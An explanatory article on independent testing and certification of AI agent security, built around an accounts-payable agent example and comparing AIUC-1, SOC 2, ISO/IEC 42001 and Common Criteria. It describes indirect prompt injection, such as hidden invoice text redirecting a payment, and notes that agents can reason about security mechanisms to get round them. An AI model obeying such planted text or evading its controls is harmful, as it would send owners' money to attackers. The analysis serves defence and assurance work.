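# Independent Testing and Certification of AI Agent Security

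## What an agent security claim is, and who can check it

Independent testing and certification of AI agent security is the examination of AI agents by people outside the company that sells them, to establish whether the company's security claims are true. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans and acts through tools, such as email, files or payments, with limited supervision. The US standards agency and two US security agencies give a similar definition in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026): typically at least one generative model, plus "scaffolding" software that equips it with tools. ("Super intelligence" is the term federal agencies have used for AI since an order of September 2026.)

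Suppose a mid-sized company buys an accounts-payable agent that reads supplier emails, matches each invoice to a purchase order and queues the payment. The vendor claims that the agent resists prompt injection, cannot pay an unapproved account and logs every action. The finance director has no particular reason to think the vendor is lying, but has no way to check whether the claims are true.

### Turning a slogan into a claim

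An outsider can check a security claim only if it specifies the product, its configuration, the security property it maintains, the attacker it withstands, and the result that would count as success. A claim that a product "resists prompt injection" specifies only the product.

Researchers have proposed several properties that a claim could name. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a survey, defines *goal integrity* as the agent pursuing its authorised objective without an adversary redirecting it. The survey also requires that an agent's actions stay within the authority its owner delegated, including when it combines tools or hands work to other agents. The finance director's main worry, that money will go to a bank account an attacker chose, is narrower than either property.

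A security claim depends just as much on the attacker. An agent can be safe against a stranger who can email the company but defenseless against an employee who can edit the supplier list.

Vendors' claims are most often vague about configuration, because one product name can cover many systems. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) treats anything that may materially affect the behaviour under evaluation as part of the configuration, including the model's weights, standing instructions, tools, filters, serving code, hardware and request routing. The paper writes the problem as r(i; c) = s, where a public name i, in a context c such as a date, region or account tier, resolves to a configuration s. The customer sees i but never s. Two companies that both run "the accounts-payable agent" may be running different systems, so a test of one is weak evidence about the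 other.

Researchers often don't state even the requirement behind a pass condition. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks, or standard test sets, for agent security and safety, and found that most never state the requirements they test. If a vendor quotes a good score on one of these benchmarks, the score doesn't show which requirement the agent met.

With the gaps filled, the first claim might read like this (the numbers are only for illustration):

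> Release 4.2 of the agent does not queue a payment to an account chosen by an attacker. This claim covers the agent with the model version and instructions listed in the annex and with its email, order and payment tools switched on. The attacker can send any emails and attachments but has no login. Testers may revise their attacks after each failure, and the claim passes if they succeed in no more than 2 of 1,000 attempts.

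A buyer may well think that 2 in 1,000 is too many. The new wording is better because it allows that objection, while nobody can object to "resists". It also makes the claim's limits clearer. Whether an attacker could make the agent leak the supplier list is outside the claim's scope, meaning the version, configuration, tools and threats that an assessment covers.

The other two claims need the same treatment. "Cannot pay an unapproved account" depends on who approves accounts. If the agent can also update supplier records, an email announcing new bank details may be enough to get the attacker's account onto the approved list. The agent could then pay the attacker without violating the claim. "Logs every action" doesn't specify whether reading an email counts as an action, or who can delete log entries.

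*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) examines six claims that operators commonly make and names the evidence that would settle each. For "the deployed agent is the one we documented", the evidence is a set of run records whose identifiers for the model, the tool definitions and controls such as approval gates match the versions in force. The paper also notes that a NIST draft on documentation covers only datasets and models, and leaves whole systems to future work. The draft therefore doesn't cover the check that blocks a payment in the accounts-payable agent, because that check is in the software around the model. Another of the six is a vendor's claim that its evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege, meaning accounts with more access than they need. The evidence for this claim includes the exact version evaluated, a comparison with a trivial baseline and a rerun with everything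 held fixed. According to the paper, even this evidence can't establish whether the result carries over to a new deployment, which is what a buyer needs to know.

### Why agents are harder to vouch for than ordinary software

Ordinary payment software also has security holes, but an assessor can usually rely on it to give the same output for the same input and to treat an invoice as data rather than as instructions. *ClawLess* (2026), a design for confining agents, lists three ways in which agents break the assumptions behind traditional security: they fetch data from arbitrary sources, they behave non-deterministically, and they can reason about security mechanisms to get round them. The third may apply even to an agent that matches invoices, because the model inside it could be the same one that writes software elsewhere.

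Because agents are non-deterministic, an agent can pass repeated tests of an attack that sometimes works. Suppose a particular malicious email works once in 200 tries. A tester who sends it once has a 99.5% chance of seeing no failure, and one who sends it 100 times still has about a 61% chance (0.995 to the power of 100). The useful measure is therefore the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the harmful outcome, reported with the number of attempts.

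The agent also has credentials that let it log in to a mailbox, access the order database and queue payments. An attacker who can steer the agent can use this access without stealing the credentials.

Attackers usually steer an agent through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text the agent reads. For example, an invoice might contain white text on a white page stating that the supplier has changed banks and that this payment should go to the new account. The model receives both the owner's instructions and the supplier's text as words, and nothing reliably marks which words are commands.

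In direct prompt injection, a user types a prompt that makes the model do something unintended or unauthorised (Swaney, 2024, summarising NIST's earlier definition). In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in content that the agent retrieves, which *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists as a document, a tool result, a ticket or a page. The accounts-payable agent mostly faces the indirect kind, since its most likely attacker is a stranger sending it email.

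NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI is the closest thing to a shared vocabulary for these claims, and it is under revision. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft that concentrates on attacks on agents and adds a separate index of them. It is open for comment until 18 December. The draft (Hamin et al., 2026, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*) builds on an older series. The March 2025 edition of that series (NIST, 2025) sorted attacks on generative AI first by the attacker's goal and then by the capability the attacker needs. The goals were to disrupt availability, violate integrity, compromise privacy, or enable misuse, which means getting around the limits on what the system may produce. Indirect prompt injection appears under more than one goal because the same technique can serve several.

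The claim that an agent "resists prompt injection" names an attack technique but doesn't specify which security property is protected. One hostile email to an accounts-payable agent could redirect a payment (integrity), another could extract the supplier list (privacy), and a third could stall the month's invoices (availability). A vendor could test only for redirected payments, find none, and advertise that the agent "resists prompt injection", which would seem to cover the supplier list as well.

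The amount of damage the attack does in practice is less clear. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, still ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on large language models, even though known incidents are few. The ranking probably owes more to how easy the attack is than to recorded losses.

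### Who does the checking

The terms for this work are older than AI and come from the certification of manufactured goods. *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard from ISO/IEC, defines its subject as the demonstration that a product, system, organisation, claim or other object fulfils specified requirements. A specified requirement is a need or expectation that somebody has stated, so a security claim has to be rewritten as a stated requirement before an assessor can measure an agent against it.

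The standard sorts assessments by who performs them:

- The first party is whoever provides the product, here the vendor.
- The second party has a user's interest in it, like the company that buys the agent.
- The third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

If the vendor hires a security consultant who works on its behalf and under its control, the standard still counts the test as first-party. A vendor that says "We had outside experts attack it" may therefore be describing a first-party test.

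Government testers are harder to classify as second or third parties. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026), a NIST centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, carries out voluntary red teaming of US agent products, attacking them on purpose to find their weaknesses. The centre does not sell the agents or, in this role, buy them. But the ISO/IEC vocabulary counts regulators that protect consumers as second parties because they represent users.

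Assessors would check the three claims about the accounts-payable agent in different ways. *Testing* means following a procedure to determine a characteristic. Here, the assessor sends the agent 1,000 hostile invoices and counts the bad payments. *Inspection* means examining something and deciding whether it conforms to requirements, using professional judgement where those requirements are general. An inspector could read the payment service's code and settings to see whether the approved-account check runs regardless of what the model outputs. *Audit* means gathering information and evaluating it objectively against requirements set beforehand. For the logging claim, an auditor could compare three months of logs with the bank's own records and find out which staff can delete entries. A serious assessment of any one claim would probably combine all three methods.

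*Certification* comes after this work. The definition, in SIST's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the Slovenian edition of the same standard, is a third party's statement that the object fulfils the specified requirements. When the vendor issues such a statement about its own product, the standard calls it a declaration. Either way, the assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". If a certified agent pays a fraudster, the buyer's remedy has to come from a contract or a statute. (The standard's general word for issuing these statements is "attestation". Engineers use the same word for something else: remote attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which code is running.)

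*Accreditation* is a formal finding, by an authority above the assessor, that the assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work.

Testing, inspection and certification companies, such as DEKRA, do all this commercially. DEKRA's *AI Testing and Certification* advertises testing, certification and training for AI systems, and warns that organisations without independent testing risk deploying systems that are insecure or unreliable. The warning is reasonable, but DEKRA sells the testing it recommends. BSI, the British standards body, argues more broadly that conformity assessment underpins confidence in products and makes trade easier.

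In the accounts-payable example, the vendor picks an assessor, usually pays it, and hands over a particular release of the agent. The assessor examines that release against a published set of requirements and issues a certificate with a stated scope. An accreditation body has separately examined the assessor, but not the agent. The finance director reads the certificate and, if careful, checks its scope and looks up the assessor's accreditation. The buyer stands to lose the money but is furthest from the evidence, because the finance director never sees the test and has to rely on the vendor, the assessor and the accreditation body.

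What a certificate covers matters as much as who issued it. Assessors can certify a management system, which is the set of policies and routines an organisation uses to run some part of its work, much as they can certify a product. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate against it could show that the vendor assigns responsibility for risks, reviews incidents and trains its staff. It would not show that release 4.2 keeps money out of an attacker's account, because the certificate can be awarded without anyone attacking release 4.2. Product certification covers the product itself, as in Common Criteria, a long-established scheme for security products. AIUC-1, a newer standard, is specifically for AI agents. Both kinds of certificate can appear as badges on the same web page, so a buyer who wants to know about the three claims should ask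 which kind each badge is.

### Four views

People who agree on these definitions still disagree about what the finance director should rely on. Supporters of independent certification want an outside assessor to check agents against a published standard, because few buyers could do that themselves. Sceptics think a certificate mostly records paperwork and a narrow scope, and that buyers read far more into it. Others would leave the testing to developers, who know their own agents best and can repeat the tests with every release. A fourth group wants vendors to build the evidence into the product, as logs and signed records that an outsider can verify.

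## The case for independent certification

Supporters of certification start from a problem the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. In a used-car market, sellers know which cars are bad, the "lemons", and buyers don't. Buyers will pay only what an average car is worth, so owners of good cars stop selling, the average car gets worse and the price falls again. The security engineer Ross Anderson applied the argument to software in 2001. Customers can't tell a secure product from an insecure one, so they won't pay extra for security, and a vendor that spends money on it loses business to vendors that don't.

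Suppose, for example, that a secure accounts-payable agent costs its vendor $50,000 a year per customer and an insecure one costs $20,000. A buyer would pay up to $60,000 a year for the secure agent and $25,000 for the insecure one. If half the agents on sale are secure and the buyer can't tell which, the buyer will pay at most the average, $42,500. The secure vendor would lose at least $7,500 a year on each customer, so it leaves the market or cuts its spending on security. Buyers end up with insecure agents, although they would have paid the full cost of a secure one.

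An honest vendor can't convince buyers that its agent is secure just by saying so, because every other vendor can make the same claim for free. A certificate gives buyers a reason to believe the claim, provided that insecure agents fail the test. If certification costs $5,000 per customer, the secure vendor can still sell at a profit. If insecure agents also pass, the certificate is no more convincing than the vendor's own claim, and a lenient scheme may even attract the vendors with the least secure agents.

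Some anecdotal evidence suggests that doubtful buyers hold back. The insurance founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that when the investor Nat Friedman ran GitHub and it launched Copilot, its AI coding assistant, "all his customers were wary of adopting it". Kvist sells a product meant to reduce that wariness, so his account is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the theory.

Certification also avoids duplicated work. If 200 companies are each considering the same ten agents, they would need 2,000 tests, while a shared scheme would need ten. Most of the companies couldn't run a good test anyway, because they lack the staff and no vendor is likely to show its source code to every prospective customer. A vendor might show it to one assessor under a confidentiality agreement. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body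 that monitors risks to the financial system), recommends considering outside assessors partly because they may be able to obtain evidence that the buyer can't.

Shared criteria also make results comparable. If one vendor reports 2 successful attacks in 1,000 and another reports 5, a buyer can't rank them unless both tests used similar attackers, gave the agents similar tools and defined success the same way. A vendor that designs its own test has an incentive to choose flattering conditions, even if it reports the results honestly.

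The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, argued in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that companies releasing AI systems should have to prove that the systems perform as claimed, and keep proving it throughout the systems' lives. The agency thought that voluntary certification, if rigorous and independent enough, could help buyers choose between systems and push vendors to compete on trustworthiness. But it concluded that requiring certification of every AI system before release would be impractical, and it noted a concern that licensing could protect large incumbents from new competitors.

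### AIUC-1, step by step

AIUC-1 is the main scheme that certifies agents themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Kvist's startup, owns the scheme and also sells insurance for AI agents. The July 2026 release has 51 requirements in six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society (which covers misuse for cyberattacks or weapons). Accountability is the largest domain, with 15 requirements, many of them for policies, plans and records. Six of the 51 requirements call for third-party testing at least once a quarter.

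AIUC lists specific measures, called controls, that satisfy each requirement. The scheme treats "should" controls as core and "may" controls as supplemental. A few whole requirements are also optional, such as flagging high-risk outputs for human review.

An agent goes through these steps:

1. **Scoping.** The vendor settles with its assessors which agent they will examine. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), a guide from the first audit firm to join the scheme, suggests starting with the agents that have the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail.
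2. **Evidence collection.** AIUC's staff gather the vendor's policies, technical documents and test procedures, and look for gaps.
3. **Repairs.** AIUC's staff help the vendor to close the gaps, which can mean rewriting policies or changing the product.
4. **Attack testing.** AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of scenarios, including prompt injection, data leakage and unsafe tool calls.
5. **Audit.** An outside audit firm examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms to the standard.
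6. **Certificate.** AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate.
7. **Retests.** AIUC repeats the attack tests at least every three months. The certificate lasts 12 months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by a vendor whose customer-service agent holds one.

Schellman says the whole process, up to the certificate, takes four to eight weeks, and Fin says four to ten. That is quick, and probably cheap enough for smaller vendors to attempt. They need to be able to afford certification if it is to avoid becoming the barrier to entry that NTIA described.

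Audit firms describe their roles differently. Schellman says it only assesses and never advises. Sensiba, another accounting firm in the scheme, describes clients working with the auditor from the start to gather evidence and identify gaps, and says auditors must review production code, configuration and logs. BSI, the British standards body, describes a narrower role in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, where its "Operational Controls Audit" covers governance, policies, processes and operational controls. "Audited by BSI" therefore does not necessarily mean that BSI tested the agent by attacking it.

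The sources are also confusing about who authorises the auditors. In a February announcement, Schellman (2026) calls itself the first "accredited" auditor for AIUC-1 in the headline but the first "authorized" one in the text. It also mentions its accreditation by ANAB, a US accreditation body, but that accreditation is for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI likewise advertises its three ISO/IEC 42001 accreditations on its AIUC page. The security executive Lenny Zeltser reports more clearly, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, that AIUC itself accredits the auditors.

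Zeltser's account fits the other evidence best. Sensiba holds provisional accreditation while it completes a "witness audit", a trial that it must finish to AIUC-1's standards. So the company that owns the scheme also checks its auditors. The payment-card industry's standards council likewise approves its own assessors, but this arrangement means that nobody outside the scheme has vouched for the auditors' competence in AIUC-1 work.

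### What the standard requires of an accounts-payable agent

The vendor's first claim was that its agent resists prompt injection. AIUC-1's requirement B001 covers this with adversarial testing at least quarterly, including prompt injection and simulated malicious tool calls. The vendor must also record the results, assign someone to fix any problems found, and track the repairs. This part of the standard bears most directly on Akerlof's problem because a vendor can't satisfy it with a policy document alone.

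Requirement D003, on unsafe tool calls, applies to the second claim, that the agent can't pay an unapproved account. Its core controls restrict the agent to approved functions, validate the parameters of each call before it runs, and cap the rate or value of transactions. Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplemental control. In AIUC's example, an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The auditor looks at the authorisation settings, limits and call records, and a separate test checks whether the agent can be made to exceed its authority.

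These are sensible controls, but a buyer still has to ask what "validate" means. It could mean checking that an account number has the right number of digits, or checking it against a supplier list that the agent can't edit, and only the second check would stop an invoice with a fraudster's bank details.

Requirement B006, on unauthorised actions, is divided similarly. Its core controls are restricting the agent to approved services and raising an alert when it goes outside them. Sandboxed execution, which means running code in an isolated environment with limited access to files, networks and credentials, is one of the supplemental examples. That is defensible for a general standard, because a sandbox matters much more for an agent that writes and runs code than for one that can only read email, look up orders and queue payments.

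The treatment of logs in E015 is harder to defend. The core controls are to record inputs, processing steps and outputs, and to store the records with suitable retention periods and access limits. Recording the full chain of an agent's actions, including the details of each tool call and approval, is supplemental, as is making the log tamper-evident so that outsiders can detect later changes. A vendor could apparently hold the certificate even if its own staff can alter the payment log without trace. myctrl.tools' *E015 Log model activity*, which reproduces an earlier version of the requirement, lists a screenshot of the logging code or settings as the typical evidence. A screenshot can show that somebody switched logging on, but not that the log is complete.

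A vendor can choose to meet the supplemental controls and a buyer can demand them, so none of this makes the standard weak. But the finance director needs the list of controls the auditor examined, because two certified agents can differ on the features that matter for payments.

The certified product closest to the running example comes from Fieldguide (2026), which makes agents for audit and advisory firms. The company's announcement names Schellman as the auditor and presents certification as validation that its agents "operate safely". KPMG has also put its own agent through the process and names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other certified companies. The certification of UiPath, an automation company, covered "more than 2,000 enterprise risk scenarios", according to AI Era's wiki page *AIUC-1*.

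The figure of 2,000 attacks measures the effort that went into the test, but a buyer also needs to know how many of them succeeded, which ones, and with which tools switched on. If vendors publish only that they passed, buyers can tell which agents met the standard but not which of two certified agents is safer. One of the main arguments for a common scheme was that it would let buyers compare agents, so AIUC could strengthen its case by requiring vendors to publish attack success rates.

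### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and STAR for AI

Most vendors that seek AIUC-1 certification will already know at least one older scheme. The schemes differ mainly in what the assessor examines.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | What the buyer gets | Who attacks the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The vendor's controls over its systems and customers' data | An auditor's report | Nobody, unless the vendor arranges it |
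| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the vendor manages AI across the organisation | A certificate for the management system | Nobody, unless the vendor arranges it |
| STAR for AI | The vendor's controls, measured against a published matrix | A registry entry, from self-assessment or an outside audit | Nobody, unless the vendor arranges it |
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent and the team that runs it | A certificate for the agent | AIUC, at least quarterly |

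Business software buyers in the US ask for a SOC 2 report more often than any other. An accounting firm examines the vendor's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and writes an opinion. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. For the accounts-payable vendor, a SOC 2 report could show that only authorised engineers can change the payment service and that the company removes access when staff leave. An attacker who steers the agent by email doesn't need that access. The AICPA is revising the criteria, and KPMG expects the new version to cover emerging technologies including AI, so this gap may narrow.

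The advantage of ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, is that its certifiers must follow strict rules. ISO published those rules as a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025. ICAEW, the English accountancy institute, notes that ISO/IEC 42006 gives the UK a framework for accrediting the bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001. Under ISO (2025), a certifier may not advise a certification client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not recommend specific solutions or carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name. It can teach a public course, but only with generic material.

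AIUC's process would break these rules if they applied to it. By Schellman's account, AIUC's service includes both helping the vendor repair its weaknesses and running the tests that show whether the repairs worked. ISO/IEC 42006 treats this combination as a conflict of interest, but it governs certifiers of management systems, so AIUC is not violating it. ISO also allows a product certification scheme to reuse the evidence from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid testing the same thing twice.

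STAR for AI comes from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry non-profit that also helped to develop AIUC-1. It is based on the CSA's AI Controls Matrix, which spans 18 domains, according to the CSA's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*. The matrix gives separate guidance to different parties, including the company that builds an AI application and the company that uses it. This helps when a payment is misdirected and each side thought the other was checking supplier records. The audit steps in the CSA's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* include confirming that the vendor's development process has security scans before deployment and logs of model versions. As in the CSA's older STAR programme for cloud services, an entry can be based on the vendor's own answers or on an outside audit, but only the audit is a third-party assessment.

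Most recently, on 19 October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines two of these schemes, SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) explains the combination to accounting firms choosing AI tools.

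Combining the two schemes makes sense because each covers a weakness in the other. Controls on engineers don't stop a stranger's invoice from redirecting a payment, and a test of the agent means little if any engineer can quietly replace it the next day. Buyers already know what a SOC 2 report is, and the AICPA has a peer review system in which accountants inspect one another's work. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA has given those reviewers guidance on quality risks in SOC 2 engagements. The combined scheme would gain some of the outside supervision it now lacks if the AICPA brought the AIUC-1 half under similar review, but not if the AICPA only lent its name.

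### Whether insurance keeps the tests honest

The main criticism of AIUC-1 is that its owner, AIUC, writes the standard, runs the attack tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance that depends on the result. A company that earns money from certified vendors has a reason to certify more of them. Zeltser calls these incentives the most consequential question about the scheme and cites the security commentator Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step.

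Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies. Bond issuers paid the agencies to rate their bonds, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is a little awkward for AIUC, because TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) describes the standard as modelled partly on Moody's ratings.

AIUC's founders answer that, unlike a rating agency, they lose money when they are wrong. If a lax test leads AIUC to certify and insure a weak agent, AIUC bears the cost of the claims. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published in AI Frontiers, uses the same idea to argue that compulsory liability insurance should replace auditors chosen by developers, because insurers would put their own capital behind their judgement of the risk.

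This argument has some merit. Moody's did not have to pay investors when a highly rated bond defaulted. AIUC also runs the attack tests itself, so a vendor that shops around for a friendly auditor still faces the same attacks. Unlike an ordinary audit firm, an insurer sees claims, so it should learn which tests predict losses.

But the reply depends first on how much of the loss AIUC bears. TBPN Digest reports that traditional insurers back the first AIUC policy, which covers the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. Suppose, using invented figures, that passing a weak agent would earn AIUC $10,000 and add two percentage points to the chance of a $1 million claim. The added expected loss would be $20,000, so an insurer that bore all of it would refuse to pass the agent. If AIUC bore only a tenth of the loss, its expected cost would be $2,000, and it would profit from passing the agent. The insurers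 behind the policy would then have the stronger reason to demand strict tests, and the buyer would be relying on their scrutiny of AIUC.

The reply also works only for agents that AIUC insures, and only for losses that the policy covers. AIUC sells certification and insurance separately, and it pays no claims for a certified vendor that doesn't buy a policy. According to TBPN Digest, the ElevenLabs policy covers data leakage and financial loss from hallucinations (false statements that the model makes up). A payment that an attacker obtains through prompt injection doesn't clearly fall under either. If a policy for the accounts-payable agent had the same coverage, AIUC would have little financial interest in testing for redirected payments.

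Even an insurer that carries the whole risk needs accurate tests more than a high pass mark, because it can insure a mediocre agent profitably if it charges enough. *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a profile of the startup (AIUC) for job seekers, describes insurance "priced on the audit". If so, AIUC may know quite precisely which certified agents are riskier and may charge more to insure them, while every buyer sees the same certificate. A finance director would then learn more about an agent's risk from its premium than from its certificate.

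AIUC is fairly candid about some of these limits. It disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warned that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods could become "a source of correlated false confidence". It also told the board that a vendor's certificate doesn't show that a particular customer has set up the product safely. The warning about relying on a few providers applies to AIUC itself, since a gap in its attack tests would affect every agent that holds its certificate.

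On balance, insurance gives AIUC a better incentive than rating agencies had, but probably not one strong enough to replace outside supervision of its tests. AIUC could make its reply much easier to check by publishing the share of certified agents it insures, the share of losses it bears and the share of agents that fail their first test. Until then, a buyer can ask the vendor whether it holds a policy and whether the policy would cover a payment redirected by a fraudulent invoice.

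## The case against relying on certificates

AIUC-1 is too new for anyone to know whether certified agents suffer fewer successful attacks than uncertified ones. Sceptics therefore argue from older schemes, especially Common Criteria, the main international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. They complain that a certificate covers much less than buyers assume, and that the vendors who pay for certificates have little reason to correct that assumption.

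### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

A government agency that buys a firewall can't practically examine its internals, so it relies on a certificate. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's study of how Common Criteria evaluations fail, reports that more than thirty countries take part in the arrangement for recognising Common Criteria certificates. An evaluation takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

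The vendor first writes a *security target*, which lists the product's security claims and specifies which parts the evaluators will examine. Often the vendor must base it on a *protection profile*, a shared list of requirements for one kind of product. The vendor then chooses and pays a licensed laboratory. The laboratory's staff set up the product using the vendor's manuals, test each claim, look for known vulnerabilities and record evidence for every verdict. Finally, a national scheme, usually run by a government agency, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The public can read the security target and a certification report, but not the laboratory's full technical report.

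In principle, this is stricter than AIUC-1, because a body that doesn't sell certificates or insurance checks the assessor's work on each product. But the certificate covers only one version of the product in one configuration, and the assessor judges the product against claims the vendor wrote.

### The chip-and-PIN terminals

The best-known case against security certification concerns the card payment terminals used in shops. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two of the most widely used models in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they bought online for less than $20 each.

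A customer inserts a bank card and types a PIN, which the terminal sends to the card's chip to be checked. The terminal must protect the PIN and the card details from anyone who tampers with it, including a dishonest shop worker. Visa had approved both models. To qualify, a terminal had to meet one of four conditions: defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000, an inserted PIN-stealing bug would be detected, inserting the bug would take more than ten hours, or inserting it would cost more than $25,000.

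Both terminals had serious defences. The Ingenico had a switch that tripped when someone opened the case, a layer of fine wiring to detect drilling, and a processor embedded in resin. These protected the terminal's cryptographic keys fairly well, but the PIN travelled to the card unencrypted along a data line that the designers had left exposed. The researchers could reach this line on the Ingenico with a bent paperclip, through an unsealed compartment at the back. On the Dione, they reached it by drilling a 0.8 mm hole and pushing in a needle.

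Attaching the tap took minutes with some practice. A criminal could then record card details and PINs from thousands of transactions, copy the cards' magnetic strips and withdraw cash. The researchers repeated the attack on a terminal in a London shop for the BBC programme *Newsnight*, with the consent of the shop's owner and the journalist whose PIN they captured.

Part of the problem was that nobody had checked how the parts of the payment system fitted together. An industry insider told the researchers that the individual modules in a similar product met or exceeded best practice, but that their designers had no guidance on the overall security design. The banks had also chosen cheaper cards that couldn't receive an encrypted PIN, saving perhaps $1 on each of 70 million accounts. The terminal therefore had to protect the data line physically, which may have been impossible for any small,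 cheap device.

APACS, the British banks' trade association, said that the Ingenico terminal had passed a "Common Criteria" evaluation. When the researchers asked for the evaluation report, GCHQ, the intelligence agency that ran the British scheme, replied that the terminal had never been certified. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it for APACS, but no national scheme had reviewed the laboratory's work. GCHQ added that reports on certified products must be public. APACS refused to release the report or name the laboratory, saying that such evaluations had to take place under non-disclosure agreements.

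GCHQ also told the researchers it would object if someone falsely called a product "Common Criteria certified", but not if they called it "Common Criteria evaluated". Few buyers would know the difference. The confusion over whether AIUC-1's auditors are "accredited" or "authorized" is a milder version of the same problem.

APACS rejected the criticism. According to the trade publication Electronic Payments International, it said that "the evaluation process did not fail", because the devices had passed at the required level of protection and against the stated kind of attacker. It also said that a tap took far more effort than the researchers claimed. The first argument is hard to reconcile with the protection profile, which required the terminal to detect a PIN tap with high probability or respond to it automatically, because the Ingenico terminal did neither.

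The case is weaker evidence against Common Criteria than people sometimes suggest, because the government review never happened. But a licensed laboratory did pass the Ingenico terminal, and Visa separately approved both models. The secrecy also made it harder to work out what had gone wrong or to discipline the laboratory.

### What the Ware Report recommended

Some of these weaknesses came from abandoning older advice. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) traces modern schemes to the Ware Report, a 1970 report on protecting classified information in shared computers by a US Defense Department task force that Willis Ware chaired. It recommended that experts acting for the authority responsible for a system should test it, and that the authority should decide how long and thorough the tests would be.

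The report also distinguished three kinds of certification. *Design certification* shows that a product's safeguards work as intended. *Installation certification* shows that the safeguards are present and working where the product is in use, and that the organisation's staff and procedures support them. *Recertification* repeats some of this work periodically.

Under the first major US scheme, known as the Orange Book, the National Security Agency evaluated products itself. Common Criteria and FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic modules, use commercial laboratories that the vendor selects and pays. A vendor will naturally prefer a laboratory that works quickly and asks few questions. To stop laboratories from competing for business by lowering their standards, governments license them and review their reports. But in 2012 Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its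 licence, and they reported that strict laboratories complained of losing business.

All these schemes, including the Orange Book, provide only design certification. For the accounts-payable agent, installation certification would mean checking the buyer's set-up, such as which mailboxes the agent reads and who can approve a new supplier. AIUC has itself warned that a vendor's certificate doesn't cover the buyer's set-up.

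The Ware Report also warned against combining certified and uncertified parts. The IBM 4758, a device that stored cryptographic keys for banks, is an example. It was protected by layers of tamper-detecting mesh, resin, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors, and it held the highest FIPS 140 rating. But the evaluation didn't cover the IBM software that controlled how banks could use the keys.

The software relied on 112-bit keys, which are far too long to guess, but it also supported older 56-bit keys. An attacker with access to the software could exploit this in three steps:

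1. Have the device create two 56-bit keys, and find both by trying every possibility. This took two days in 2001.
2. Join the two known keys to make one 112-bit key, which the software accepted as strong.
3. Export the bank's other keys encrypted under the joined key, and decrypt them.

Finding the two short keys takes at most 2 × 2^56 = 2^57 guesses, compared with up to 2^112 for an ordinary 112-bit key. The attacker did not need to touch the mesh or the sensors.

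An accounts-payable agent could fail in much the same way. An assessor might certify the service that blocks payments to unapproved accounts, and the buyer might then connect a tool that lets the agent edit the approved list. The agent could then add an account to the list and pay it, even though the certified service still worked exactly as it did in the test.

Murdoch and colleagues accept that there were good economic reasons to bring in commercial laboratories. The Ware Report's arrangement also suited a setting where one authority ordered the tests and was responsible for the system. In card payments, banks have cited certification when customers dispute withdrawals, often without disclosing the reports. A customer who can't read the report can't show that the evaluators never considered the relevant attack. The finance director would face a similar problem after a fraudulent payment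 if the vendor shared only its certificate.

### How evaluations go wrong

Patel describes nine classes of failure, following an evaluation from start to finish. The vendor can draw the boundary of the evaluation badly, claim a protection profile that the product can't satisfy, or describe features that the product lacks. The evidence can be poor, the cryptography can come from suppliers whose work the vendor doesn't understand, and the parts that are hardest to test can get the least testing. The search for vulnerabilities is limited, and the manuals may not lead customers to the tested configuration. The product and its settings also change after certification.

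Boundary problems apply most readily to AI agents. A security target can assume that the product's surroundings, rather than the product itself, perform a security function. The accounts-payable vendor might assume that the buyer's email filter removes forged messages, that staff confirm new bank details by phone, and that the accounting system protects the supplier list. Each assumption is reasonable, but together they exclude from the evaluation most of the ways a fraudster would redirect a payment.

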